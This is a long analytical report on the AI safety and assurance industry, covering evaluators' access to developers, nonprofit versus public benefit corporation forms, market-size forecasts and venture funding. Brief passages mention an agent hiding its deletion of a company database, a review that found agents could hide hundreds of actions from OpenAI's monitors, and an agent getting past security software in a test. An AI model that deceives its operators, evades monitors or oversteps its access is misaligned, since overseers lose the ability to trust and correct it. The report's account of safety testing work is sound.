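OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. AI companies also worry that assessors could take secrets to rivals, which is reasonable because Apollo and METR test models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI already had a way to reduce this risk during the summer, when the researchers from METR and Redwood used OpenAI's devices on site and never took them off the premises. It could let assessors read Slack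 in the same way.

Apollo, METR and Transluce all settled for less access or narrower assessments than they wanted. In late September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) called for "employee-equivalent access". It argued that tests on a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed in October. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. METR and Transluce don't seem to have gained better access than Apollo by being nonprofits.

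### What each legal form changes

| | Nonprofit (METR, Transluce) | PBC (Apollo Research, Goodfire) |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | None | Usually founders, staff and investors |
| Directors' duty | Serve the charitable purpose | Balance profit with a public benefit |
| Who can enforce that duty | Mainly state attorneys general | Shareholders with at least 2% of the shares |
| Money from a sale | Stays with a charity | Goes to shareholders |
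| Grants | Donors can usually deduct them from tax | Possible, but with no deduction and more paperwork for foundations |
| Other capital | Mainly loans | Investors who buy shares |
| Pay | Reasonable salaries | Salaries and shares |

Nonprofit and for-profit testers both have to negotiate the right to publish with each developer. Either can turn down customers, although a company that depends on sales has more to lose by doing so.

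Startups usually incorporate in Delaware, where the law requires directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The law doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Directors satisfy the duty if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and don't choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve.

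Almost any serious decision passes that test. Suppose a PBC that tests models must choose between publishing an embarrassing finding and keeping a $5 million contract. A court would probably let the directors publish and cite the public benefit, or withhold the finding and argue that the contract pays for years of useful research.

Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue over the balancing duty, and in a young startup these are mostly founders and investors, who gain when directors favour profit. Members of the public and foundations that paid for the original research can't sue unless they own shares. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit every two years, but Delaware doesn't require it to publish the report. Since 2020, shareholders have generally been able to give up PBC status with a simple majority of the shares.

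In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a 2026 article in the Arizona State Law Journal, Weiss is sceptical of special legal forms for related reasons. Founders often choose them to protect directors from shareholders who want more profit. But directors of an ordinary corporation already have wide discretion to spend on safety if they can plausibly say it will pay off eventually, and courts rarely second-guess them. Startup investors also rarely sue over such decisions because suing damages their reputation. On Weiss's argument, PBC status therefore gives directors little extra freedom.

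Weiss also doubts that giving outsiders formal control does much good, because whoever supplies the money, computing power or expertise can still put pressure on them. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its formal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after most employees threatened to leave. Outside directors may also know too little about the product to spot a danger that its engineers missed.

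Apollo uses a more modest version of this approach. It reserves one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, holds the seat. If the board grows to six, it will have two such seats. Mission directors would be a minority in both cases, and Apollo announced no veto for them, so the other directors could presumably outvote them. Kokotajlo could still resign publicly, which would hurt Apollo because it sells assessments that customers need to trust.

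Profit caps, which OpenAI once used to limit investors' returns, have different weaknesses. Some investors care more about other benefits than about those returns. A cloud company might invest $10 million with its return capped at $100 million, then sell the startup $50 million of computing a year. The cap doesn't limit its profit on those sales.

Caps can also make investors less willing to wait. Suppose investors could sell a startup now for $100 million or wait for a safer product that has a one-in-five chance of making the company worth $1 billion but would otherwise leave it worthless. Waiting is worth $200 million on average, but if a cap limited the investors to $300 million in total, it would be worth only $60 million to them and they would prefer to sell. Weiss warns that capped investors may resist any strategy that gives up value today for possible gains later, including stricter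 safety standards.

Weiss writes about developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which need far more money than a testing company does. Apollo's backers put up less and may care more about its purpose. Weiss's concern that unusual structures deter investors also seems weaker here, since Apollo says its seed round was oversubscribed.

Nonprofit directors have a clearer duty, but hardly anyone checks on them. Donors usually can't sue. State attorneys general can, but they oversee huge numbers of charities and seldom investigate small ones. They do step in on large cases, as when California and Delaware set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

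The more reliable protection is that a nonprofit has no owners who could profit from selling it. After Promptfoo and Goodfire, OpenAI could make Apollo's shareholders an offer too. METR has no shareholders, and if its directors sold its assets, the money would have to stay in charitable use. OpenAI could still hire METR's staff, much as Anthropic hired Humanloop's, and METR wouldn't be worth much without them.

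### Independence from customers and donors

The three organisations' records only partly support the claim that nonprofits are more independent. METR can do work that no customer would buy. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a June 2025 evaluation of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers, in which neither company took part. METR didn't need permission because anyone could download the models.

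A nonprofit still needs permission to examine unreleased models, and its legal form doesn't help much in getting it. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers shared their most capable internal models but also approved which private information METR could disclose. A nonprofit that loses a developer's goodwill loses access to that developer's unreleased models, even though it may not lose any income.

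Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo, soon after becoming a company, declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February 2026, 16 days after the PBC announcement. The refusal shows that a company can say no to a major developer, but one case isn't much evidence, especially so early, before investors had much time to expect results.

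As sales of Watcher grow, Apollo may face a conflict of interest. OpenAI's Codex is a coding agent, the kind of system Apollo's tools are meant to monitor. If Apollo reports that such agents often misbehave, more companies may want to buy monitoring. But if it offends OpenAI, it may find it harder to make its tools work with Codex or to get access for its next assessment. The conflict could bias Apollo's findings in either direction. Transluce has less at stake because OpenAI isn't paying it and it has no investors expecting a return.

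Nonprofits have to please donors instead, and AI safety has few large ones. METR's 2024 grant of about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from wealthy donors, would be hard to replace with small gifts. Two of the largest donors to AI safety work, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic, so a tester that refuses developers' money could still depend on someone whose wealth rises with a developer's share price. This conflict is weaker than when a developer pays for its own assessment, because donors usually aren't the ones being tested.

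### Staff, software and the limits of money

Apollo became a company partly to grow, and its pilot involves six people for four months, or 24 person-months of work. The METR and Redwood review in the summer took two researchers three weeks, or about one and a half person-months. Even a nonprofit team that small can get a developer to make changes. The review found several vulnerabilities, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its live safeguards, though METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

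More money would have helped some of this work. The investigators who studied the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warned that the agents' judgment was significantly worse than a human researcher's. A larger team could have read more of the records. But investors' money couldn't have bought the investigators more time on site. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI at first allowed them only two days, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

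A company can also offer its staff shares. A 0.5% stake in a testing company worth $50 million is worth $250,000 on paper. If the company issued no new shares and later sold for $1 billion, that stake would bring $5 million. A nonprofit can't match that, so it may lose researchers. But shares also give staff a reason to welcome a buyer, even a developer whose models they have been testing.

The argument for becoming a company is strongest for software, because it is easier to expand than testing and investors will fund it before it earns anything. Embedded assessments are harder to expand because they need experienced people who can work inside one developer for months, and the developer decides how many to admit. Apollo raised its seed money for its product team but still expects philanthropy to help pay for its governance work and some of its research.

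## How large the market is

Apollo Research expects a large market for AI safety. Published forecasts for 2030 range from just under $8 billion to $276 billion, mainly because forecasters count different things. Some include only software that protects a company's AI systems from attack, while others add audits, consulting and technologies that don't exist yet.

### What enterprises spend on securing AI

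Gartner (2026), a research company that many businesses consult before buying technology, expects spending on securing AI to reach $2.8 billion in 2026, $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. It puts growth in 2026 at 83%, which implies spending of about $1.5 billion in 2025. Gartner doesn't explain in its announcement how it arrived at these figures, but it divides them by type of product. The examples in this table are illustrations.

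| Type of product | Spending in 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI application security | $508 million | A guardrail on a bank's customer-service agent |
| AI usage control | $433 million | A tool that stops staff pasting customer records into a chatbot |
| AI governance platforms | $275 million | A register of a company's AI systems and who approved them |
| AI gateways | $251 million | The gateway that sends a bank's messages to its guardrail |
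| Other | $1,368 million | Not itemised |
| Total | $2,835 million | |

Gartner's breakdown is the best public guide to what enterprises buy, although it comes from analysts rather than a survey of buyers. Nearly half the money is in "other", so readers can't tell what much of the money is spent on. None of the four named types is a test of whether a model deceives its developer or could help someone make a weapon.

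Gartner expects large vendors to keep their lead in governance platforms and gateways, which often build on systems that customers already have. Startups are mainly entering application security and usage control, which are together worth $941 million in 2026. Gartner expects larger security companies to buy many of these startups, as Check Point bought Lakera.

Startups seem to earn only a small part of the total, judging by the few revenue figures that safety companies have disclosed. Arize had about $25 million in annual recurring revenue when Dynatrace bought it. Irregular has said only that its revenue was in the "millions", and Gray Swan and Fiddler have published growth rates without a starting figure. It would take more than 110 companies the size of Arize to earn Gartner's figure of $2.8 billion, and Dell'Oro Group's *AI Systems Security Market to Rise from Zero to Nearly $8 B* (2026)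 counts only about 60 vendors. Either large security companies earn most of the money or Gartner's figure is too high.

Large vendors' revenue from AI protection is hard to measure because they often sell it as part of a bigger contract. If a bank pays $1 million for firewalls, computer protection and a guardrail, one analyst might attribute $50,000 to the guardrail and a second might attribute $150,000. Neither would be clearly wrong, but if they split other contracts the same way, their estimates of the market would differ by a factor of three.

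Dell'Oro, which studies the network and security industries, says the market is starting from "essentially zero" and will reach nearly $8 billion by 2030. Gartner expects spending to reach about that level by 2028. Dell'Oro describes the market as protection for the AI models, agents and workflows that enterprises run, so its forecast may leave out some of what Gartner counts, such as controls on employees' use of outside chatbots.

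Much larger figures for "AI security" usually include ordinary security products that use AI. A program that uses AI to detect intruders on a company's network, for example, doesn't make any AI system safer. *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027* (Tarre, 2026) explains that Gartner leaves these products out. Morningstar's *Cybersecurity Landscape Report 2026* projects a $60 billion AI security market by 2030, and its description of that market includes automation and protection for cloud computing.

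Even on Gartner's figures, companies spend little on securing AI compared with what they spend on information security overall. Gartner (2025) put that worldwide total at $213 billion in 2025 and forecast $240 billion for 2026. It has since raised the 2026 forecast to $247.5 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog. Spending on securing AI would be just over 1% of that. When Ralston compares AI safety to cybersecurity, he is therefore describing what he hopes the market will become.

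### The $276 billion forecast

Juniper Ventures, a venture capital firm, has made the largest forecast. It expects the market for "AI assurance technology" to grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, according to *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a paper urging the British government to support the industry. The market would have to more than double each year on average. By 2030 it would be almost three-quarters the size of the information security market, which Gartner expects to reach $372.8 billion that year.

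Juniper's very broad definition covers methods for aligning AI systems with their developers' goals, security for models and the hardware they run on, auditing tools, risk management, and ways to identify AI-generated content and AI agents. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways note that it includes technologies that "do not yet exist or are still in their infancy", such as hardware with built-in monitoring. Forecasters therefore have to guess both whether engineers can make such products work and whether anyone will buy them.

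Juniper also benefits from a high forecast. According to DNV, a Norwegian assurance company that has committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund, Juniper invests only in AI assurance, and a firm raising money for such a fund wants investors to believe that the market will be enormous. The forecast may still be right, but it isn't persuasive without evidence from a party that has less to gain.

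The British paper uses the $276 billion figure to estimate that British companies could earn almost $24 billion a year by 2030 if the UK took 8.5% of the market, as it did in cybersecurity in 2022. The multiplication is correct, but the estimate is only as reliable as the $276 billion figure.

### The UK's count of firms

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing 12,572 people and adding £1.01 billion to the economy. The consultancy Frontier Economics did the analysis for the department.

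The £1.01 billion is gross value added, the value of what firms produce minus what they buy from other firms. A company that sells £1 million of audits and spends £300,000 on software and computing adds £700,000. Value added is therefore lower than revenue, and most of it goes to wages and profits. DSIT's total comes to about £80,000 per employee, so it depends heavily on how many people DSIT counted as working on assurance.

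The British figure for 2024 converts to about $1.3 billion, close to the 2025 world total that Gartner's growth rate implies. Both can be right, because DSIT includes consulting, training and audits, while Gartner describes its market as software and platforms. DSIT also counts more kinds of supplier. Only 84 of its firms specialise in assurance. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified companies, and 33 are businesses that use AI and do assurance in-house. The specialists account for £360 million, an average of about £4.3 million each.

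In November 2024 DSIT put the market at £1.01 billion and said it could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at roughly the rate of the previous five years. Ten months later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) kept the same starting figure but raised the potential to £18.8 billion, provided that barriers to using AI came down. The older forecast implies growth of about 18% a year and the newer one about 30%, a difference that almost triples the result over 11 years. In June 2026 the trade association techUK was still citing the 2024 starting figure alongside the higher forecast.

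DSIT also surveyed 1,347 business leaders and found that 98% had heard of risk assessments and 94% of compliance audits, but only 35% knew of red teaming. This suggests that risk assessments and audits are easier to sell, because a seller of red teaming first has to explain what it is. DSIT's economic analysis found that most customers for assurance want to protect their reputation.

Spending is also a poor measure of quality. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measurements that could cause harm. If a lender buys a faulty fairness tool, the market grows by the tool's price even if the lender's decisions get worse.

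### The estimates side by side

Market research companies disagree about the market's size even when they use the same name for it. For "AI trust, risk and security management" in 2024, Market Research Future's *Ai Trust Risk Security Management Market* gives $20.29 billion, while *Global AI Trust, Risk & Security Management Market* gives $2.34 billion. SecurityWorldMarket's *Market for securing AI set to balloon to $11.61 billion by 2031* reports a third estimate from MarketsandMarkets, $3.09 billion for 2026. New Market Pitch's *What is the latest update in the AI safety market?* forecasts an "AI safety market" of $13.4 billion in 2030, and its growth rate of 25% a year implies about $5.5 billion in 2026.

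| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Earlier figure | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Spending on software to secure AI | $2.8 billion (2026) | $7.7 billion (2028) |
| Dell'Oro | Security for enterprises' AI systems | Near zero (2026) | Nearly $8 billion (2030) |
| MarketsandMarkets | AI trust, risk and security | $3.09 billion (2026) | $11.61 billion (2031) |
| New Market Pitch | "AI safety" | $5.5 billion (2026, implied) | $13.4 billion (2030) |
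| Market Research Future | AI trust, risk and security | $20.29 billion (2024) | $173.68 billion (2035) |
| Morningstar | AI security, including AI used for defence | – | $60 billion (2030) |
| Juniper Ventures | Assurance technology, some not yet invented | $1.6 billion (2023) | $276 billion (2030) |
| UK government | Value added by assurance firms in the UK | £1.01 billion (2024) | £18.8 billion (2035) |

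The British figure for 2024 is the only one in the table backed by a published count of firms and workers. The estimates of software spending from Gartner, Dell'Oro and MarketsandMarkets are close enough to suggest a market of at most a few billion dollars in 2026. The three firms may have used some of the same information, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

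### An estimate from below

A rough calculation from the number of buyers gives a useful check on these totals. For enterprises, the yearly market is

organisations × share that buy × yearly spending per buyer

Check Point alone has more than 100,000 customers, so 100,000 is a reasonable, perhaps low, guess for the number of organisations large enough to buy a separate product for AI. If 10% of them do, and each spends $100,000 a year, the market is $1 billion a year.

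AI developers need a separate calculation because there are so few of them. Suppose that ten developers each hire four outside companies for testing or interpretability, at $2 million a year per contract. They would spend $80 million a year in total. The contract value is a guess based on Irregular, whose revenue was in the "millions". If that meant $6 million, all from the three developers that Sequoia Capital named, each would have paid an average of $2 million.

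The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Resulting market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Enterprises** | | | | |
| Organisations | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | $0.5 billion to $2 billion |
| Share that buy | 3% | 10% | 30% | $0.3 billion to $3 billion |
| Yearly spending per buyer | $50,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $0.5 billion to $2 billion |
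| **AI developers** | | | | |
| Developers | 5 | 10 | 15 | $40 million to $120 million |
| Outside companies per developer | 2 | 4 | 8 | $40 million to $160 million |
| Yearly value of each contract | $0.5 million | $2 million | $5 million | $20 million to $200 million |

The share of enterprises that buy matters most because it is the most uncertain figure. At $100,000 per buyer, about 28% of the organisations would have to buy to reach Gartner's $2.8 billion. That seems high, though not impossible, for 2026, when many companies still get basic guardrails free from their AI developer. A good survey of what companies paid for in the past year would improve the estimate more than another forecast would.

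The estimate for developers depends most on the value of each contract, and those contracts are private. The number of developers has little effect because so few companies train the strongest models. With every developer assumption at its highest value, the market is only $600 million. In the middle case, a startup with a quarter of developers' outside spending would earn $20 million a year. Given these numbers, it makes sense that Gray Swan wants to sell to enterprises.

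The enterprise estimate ranges from $75 million, if all three assumptions are low, to $12 billion, if all three are high. Even so, Juniper's forecast of $276 billion looks implausible, because all 100,000 organisations would have to spend $2.76 million a year each for the market to reach it.

### How much venture capital has gone in

Records of venture deals are more reliable than market forecasts because they count money already raised. According to PitchBook data in Axios' *Inside the startup market trying to capitalize on AI security* (2023), AI security startups raised $122.2 million in 2022 and $130.7 million in the first three quarters of 2023. Deciding which companies to count is difficult, and it has become harder as more security companies have added AI to their products.

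New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* counts only companies whose main business is reducing harm from AI systems, and only rounds of at least $300,000 whose size is public. By its count, these companies raised $369 million in 20 rounds in 2024, $626 million in 25 rounds in 2025, and $439 million in nine rounds in 2026 up to May.

Because the total covers only nine rounds, it depends heavily on which companies are included. LMArena and Goodfire raised $150 million each, together more than two-thirds of the total. LMArena's rankings are useful to anyone choosing a chatbot but only loosely connected to safety, and without LMArena the total falls by a third. The total also leaves out Gray Swan's $40 million round, announced on 28 May, perhaps because New Market Pitch had already closed its list.

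New Market Pitch's totals for AI safety fundraising don't match. Its *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* reports $817 million from the start of 2025 to March 2026. But its other list has $626 million for 2025 alone, and adding four rounds from early 2026 (LMArena, Goodfire, JetStream Security and Fiddler) would bring that to $990 million. New Market Pitch also includes JetStream's $34 million round in *All the fundraising deals in the AI governance market*, so adding its safety and governance totals would count that round twice.

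Wider definitions of the market produce far larger funding totals. Software Strategies Blog (2026) lists ten "agentic AI security" startups that have together raised $3.6 billion. Two of them, Cyera and Saviynt, account for about $2.7 billion. Cyera mainly protects companies' data, and Saviynt controls which people and programs can use which systems. Both do work that matters for AI agents, but they would have plenty of customers even without AI agents. In a separate tally, Software Strategies Blog found only 13 companies that focused specifically on securing AI systems. Together they had raised $414 million, less than the $700 million Saviynt raised in a single round.

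Companies building AI-driven security tools made up 50.5% of the world's cybersecurity venture deals in 2025, according to PitchBook (2025). An investor could label all of these deals "AI security" even if none of the companies tested or protected AI models.

### Venture money and grants

Apart, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, put funding for AI safety at $250 million a year in its post *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*. The post looks ahead to 2024 and 2025, so 2023 is probably the fairest year to compare. AI security startups raised about $174 million that year, if they kept the pace of the first three quarters in the fourth. Funding for AI safety was therefore probably still larger than venture investment in AI security. But the $250 million may include money from governments or companies as well as donors, in which case philanthropic funding alone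 exceeded venture investment by less, or not at all.

Venture investment had probably overtaken grants for safety work by 2025. New Market Pitch's figure of $626 million would be two and a half times the grant total if that total had stayed at $250 million. But grants may well have grown too. BlueDot's comparison puts giving by some of the largest safety grantmakers at about $180 million a year, which suggests that the total could be well above $250 million, though there is no reliable figure for total grants in 2025.

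Most of the venture money in 2025 went to work that a safety grantmaker would be unlikely to fund, such as software that stops employees pasting secrets into a chatbot. The clearest exceptions among the companies described earlier are Goodfire, which raised $50 million that year, and Irregular, which announced $80 million. Grantmakers already fund similar work at universities and nonprofits, including interpretability and tests of dangerous abilities. The two companies' $130 million is about a fifth of New Market Pitch's total for 2025, although its list may not include both.

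That fifth is a generous estimate of what investors spent on such work. A venture round usually has to last a startup about two years, so $130 million pays for perhaps $65 million of work a year. If half of that goes on sales staff and projects such as Goodfire's biology research, about $33 million remains, roughly an eighth of Apart's $250 million. On these assumptions, grants paid for much more of the research that safety researchers care about, even though investors put more money into companies with "safety" in their descriptions.

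The proportion looks higher in 2026, mainly because of Goodfire. Goodfire and Gray Swan raised $190 million between January and May, about 40% of New Market Pitch's total after adding Gray Swan's round to it. Without Goodfire, the proportion would be 12%. A few investors' opinion of one interpretability company can therefore change how much of the market appears to be commercial safety research rather than ordinary security.

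None of these comparisons includes AI developers' spending on their own safety teams, which may be larger than either grants or venture investment. Apart contrasted its $250 million with the $67 billion a year spent on AI development, which makes safety look like less than half a percent of the total. A commenter objected that much of the $67 billion pays for reliability, monitoring, interpretability and alignment work, a point conceded in the reply. Developers don't publish a comparable figure for this spending. If one developer employed 200 safety researchers at $1 million each, including computing, it would spend $200 million a year, two and a half times the middle estimate of what all developers combined buy from outside companies.

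## What venture capital rewards in safety work

On the middle estimate of what AI developers buy from outside companies, a startup that received a quarter of that spending would have $20 million in annual revenue. Whether that would satisfy its investors depends largely on the size of their fund.

A venture fund needs its companies to be worth, in total,

C = m × F / s

where F is the size of the fund, m the multiple it wants to return, and s the share of each company it still owns at the exit. A $200 million fund that aims to triple its money and owns 15% needs companies worth $4 billion. A $20 million fund with 10% needs $600 million.

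Suppose each fund backs 20 companies and half fail. The ten survivors must sell for an average of $400 million in the large fund and $60 million in the small one. GoingVC's *The Venture Divide* says most exits are far below $1 billion, often acquisitions for $50 million to $300 million. The small fund can therefore succeed with ordinary sales, but the large one needs at least a few exceptional ones. Tunguz finds a similar gap in *How to Align Founder and VC Incentives*. In his example, successful companies must sell for an average of $150 million in a $50 million fund and $400 million in a $500 million fund, even though he assumes the larger fund owns much more of each company.

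The next table applies the same invented stakes to one invented price and three from this market.

| Price of the company | Returned to a $200 million fund with 15% | Returned to a $20 million fund with 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $190 million (roughly Lakera's price) | 0.14 times the fund | 0.95 times |
| $300 million (invented) | 0.23 times | 1.5 times |
| $915 million (Arize) | 0.69 times | 4.6 times |
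| $5 billion (OpenAI's reported idea for Goodfire) | 3.75 times | 25 times |

A $300 million sale would bring the large fund $45 million, less than a quarter of its capital, and most of its $600 million target would still have to come from other companies. The same sale would return one and a half times the small fund's capital.

Suppose the founders can take the $300 million or turn it down for a one-in-ten chance of reaching $4 billion, and get nothing if they fail. If everyone's stake stays the same, the gamble is worth an average of $60 million to the large fund, and success would meet its entire target. The fund has 19 other companies to spread the risk. The small fund would gain slightly on average too, but nine times out of ten it would lose a sale that could have repaid all its investors. A founder with 20% would be giving up a certain $60 million and has no other companies to fall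 back on.

For a safety startup, the gamble usually means selling to more kinds of customers. At ten times revenue, the company that earns $20 million from AI developers would sell for $200 million. That would return all of the small fund but only 15% of the large one, so a partner at the large fund has good reason to ask what the company could sell to banks.

Venture investors need companies that have a chance of becoming very large, but they don't necessarily want revenue soon. Menlo Ventures first backed Anthropic in 2023, before Anthropic had a product or any revenue, and also backed Goodfire (Menlo Ventures, 2026). In June 2026 Menlo raised another $3 billion, split between early and later investments. To triple that money with 15% stakes, it would need its companies to be worth $60 billion in total, the equivalent of 12 companies like Goodfire worth $5 billion each.

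Small funds also seem to produce the best results. Walker (2025), in *Small VC Funds Outperform Larger Ones After 8 Years*, reports that among the top tenth of funds, those with $1 million to $10 million had higher multiples than any larger group. These multiples partly reflect estimated values of unsold investments, and they are weak evidence of how a typical small fund performs. Managers still have a reason to raise larger funds, because they usually charge a yearly fee of around 2% of the fund, or $400,000 on $20 million and $60 million on $3 billion. In LifeSciVC's *Atlas XIV And Reflections On The VC Math Problem* (2024), a biotech investor describes the temptation to raise more money for the fees and explains why his firm limits its fund size.

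### The cases compared

| Organisation | Founding aim | Present product | Who pays | Legal form | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Find models' failures before release | Guardrails in Cisco's security platform | Enterprises | Part of Cisco | Sold, 2024 |
| Fiddler, Arthur | Monitor scoring models | Control of AI agents | Enterprises | For-profit | Independent |
| Lakera | Protect AI applications | Guardrails for chatbots and agents | Enterprises | Part of Check Point | Sold, 2025 |
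| Haize Labs | Find models' failures automatically | Tools and tests for Beacon's software companies | Beacon | Part of Beacon | Sold, 2026 |
| Gray Swan | Find and fix weaknesses in models | Attack competitions, automated attacks, guardrail | Mainly AI developers | For-profit | Independent |
| Goodfire | Reduce catastrophic risks through interpretability | Interpretability platform, work inside OpenAI | Scientists and businesses; OpenAI's terms are private | PBC | Independent |
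| Promptfoo | Test applications built on language models | The same, free and in OpenAI's Frontier | OpenAI and its customers | Part of OpenAI | Sold, 2026 |
| Irregular | Measure models' ability to attack computers | The same | AI developers | For-profit | Independent |
| Conjecture | Align AI more capable than people | None | Nobody | For-profit | Closing by March 2026 |
| Elicit | Let people check a machine's reasoning | Search and review of scientific papers | Drug companies and other researchers | PBC, from a nonprofit | Independent |
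| AIUC | Certify and insure AI agents | The same | Vendors of agents | For-profit | Independent |
| Apollo Research | Detect scheming | Assessments, monitoring of coding agents | Customers, investors and donors | PBC, from a nonprofit | Independent |
| METR, Transluce | Test models for dangerous abilities or hidden misbehaviour | The same | Mainly donors | Nonprofit | Independent |

An organisation's customers are a better predictor of its work than its legal form. Gray Swan and Irregular test unreleased models because AI developers pay them to. Elicit is a public benefit corporation, but its customers mostly want to read medical papers faster. Companies that sell to enterprises have ended up with similar products (guardrails, monitoring and control of agents), whatever they started with.

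Haize Labs and Conjecture fit this pattern poorly. Haize Labs moved towards enterprises even though it already had Anthropic and OpenAI as customers, and Conjecture dropped most of its original research before investors or customers had much power over it.

Most of the companies that sold went to buyers with large customer bases. Fiddler and Arthur have stayed independent in the same business, so a sale isn't inevitable, though neither has published enough to show that staying independent is financially worthwhile. Goodfire's managers reportedly stayed independent because the company could be worth more later, a reason that would also appeal to a large fund.

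All three PBCs still do something recognisably related to their founding aim. This is weak evidence that the legal form helps, because founders who choose it probably care more about the aim already. The organisations in the table are also among the best known in the field, so it can't show how often safety startups in general fail, sell or drift from their aims. Investors may not care much whether a startup is a PBC. A founder of Fulcrum Research, another safety startup, wrote in a comment on *The case for AGI safety products* that no seed investor had seemed to mind that it was one.

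### The case for companies

Supporters' first argument for safety companies is about funding. BlueDot Impact argues that a company can find another investor if one loses interest, whereas a nonprofit depends on the priorities of a few grantmakers. Grant funding does appear to be concentrated. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list that relies partly on guesses, estimates that the listed funders gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025, about $400 million of it from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mostly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

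The same list makes grants look less scarce. Its 2025 total is more than twice the older figure of $250 million and close to New Market Pitch's $626 million for venture investment in safety companies. The list projects about $1.8 billion for 2026, although it counts some grants twice and estimates one large funder's total by doubling the figure for the first half of the year. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* also describes a bet that much more philanthropic money is coming, and a concern that too few organisations exist to use it. If that money arrives, founders will have less reason to start a company just because grants are hard to get.

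Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues in *The case for AGI safety products* that organisations could soon spend $10 million to $100 million on computing to automate safety research. He thinks private investors would usually supply such sums faster than donors if the work has a business case.

Customers also supply information. A startup that monitors thousands of coding agents may see failures that a laboratory test wouldn't produce, such as an agent deleting a company's database and then hiding it. BlueDot makes a similar argument about researchers who never deal with deployed systems. But the best examples may contain a customer's private code, so other researchers can't see them. Lakera could publish the attacks it collected because they came from players instead of customers.

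Hobbhahn judges a safety startup by whether the product its customers want also reduces extreme risks. If it doesn't, he considers selling it harmful, because sales will pull the company away from more useful work. He is most hopeful about monitoring, because the same records may help a bank learn when an agent has broken something by accident and help a safety researcher learn when one has done so on purpose. This works only if future systems are similar enough to today's for the same methods to apply. Hobbhahn acknowledges that nobody has yet verified the idea in practice, and Apollo's own product is too new to show whether it is right.

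BlueDot's third argument is that a startup can make a whole system safer from any of several points in the supply chain. A card payment passes through several companies, each of which can stop a fraud before it reaches the bank, and an AI agent's request likewise passes through gateways, guardrails and monitors. BlueDot adds that governments can more easily require safety measures once companies can buy them. Illinois's audit law fits this argument, since it depends on auditors being ready by 2028.

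The cases support the argument about the supply chain, but mostly for companies that were acquired. Promptfoo and Lakera reached many more customers through the companies that bought them. Gray Swan is an exception because it partnered with Snowflake while staying independent.

Ralston thinks safety makes people willing to use a technology at all. He points out that about five billion passengers a year board aircraft without much thought because flying has become so safe. Aviation is a favourable example for his argument, because an airline whose plane crashes loses its own aircraft and passengers. The example also leaves out how much of that safety came from governments, which license pilots, ground unsafe aircraft and investigate crashes.

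Apart Research tried to find out whether people could come up with suitable companies. *Can startups be impactful in AI safety?* sets three conditions: the company's profits must depend entirely on making AI safer, its founders must have deep technical knowledge, and it must not compete with the developers of the strongest models. Apart and its partners, including people from Juniper Ventures, then held a weekend competition that drew 101 sign-ups and 11 finished entries. One entry proposed paying outsiders to solve companies' safety problems, and a reviewer who had launched something similar warned that the supply of such work would soon run out. The organisers were "cautiously optimistic" afterwards, mainly because participants were enthusiastic, which is very weak evidence. No company in the table clearly meets the first condition.

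### The case against, tested on the same companies

Critics reply that revenue helps a company move quickly but doesn't ensure that it works on the right problems. Customers buy what helps them, so a startup that listens to them will first solve the problems they will pay to fix. Haize Labs, which ended up serving makers of campground software, is an example.

Venture capital can reward someone who takes a dangerous ability seriously before most people do, and Irregular is the best example. According to Sequoia Capital, Irregular's Dan Lahav predicted in one of his first meetings with the firm that AI would soon get past the security software on a company's computers by itself, then showed an agent doing so in a test. Sequoia backed him. It helped that AI developers were willing to pay to have that ability measured.

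A commenter on Hobbhahn's post suggests that founders could get around this problem by building whatever sells, then returning with more money and staff to build the safer product. Many successful companies have changed product at least once, but none of the startups in the table has clearly left safety work and returned to it. By the time a company could afford to return, it would have employees, investors and customers who had chosen it for a different product.

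Safety claims can also turn into marketing. Check Point advertised a far lower false-alarm rate for Lakera's guardrail than outside researchers measured, though the researchers probably tested its strictest setting. A citation in a system card helps Gray Swan win customers even if the developer changed nothing. AIUC earns more when it issues more certificates. Nonprofits face some of the same temptation because they have to impress donors. For both, the remedy is for someone with nothing to sell to test the claims and publish the results, as *BELLS-O* did for guardrails.

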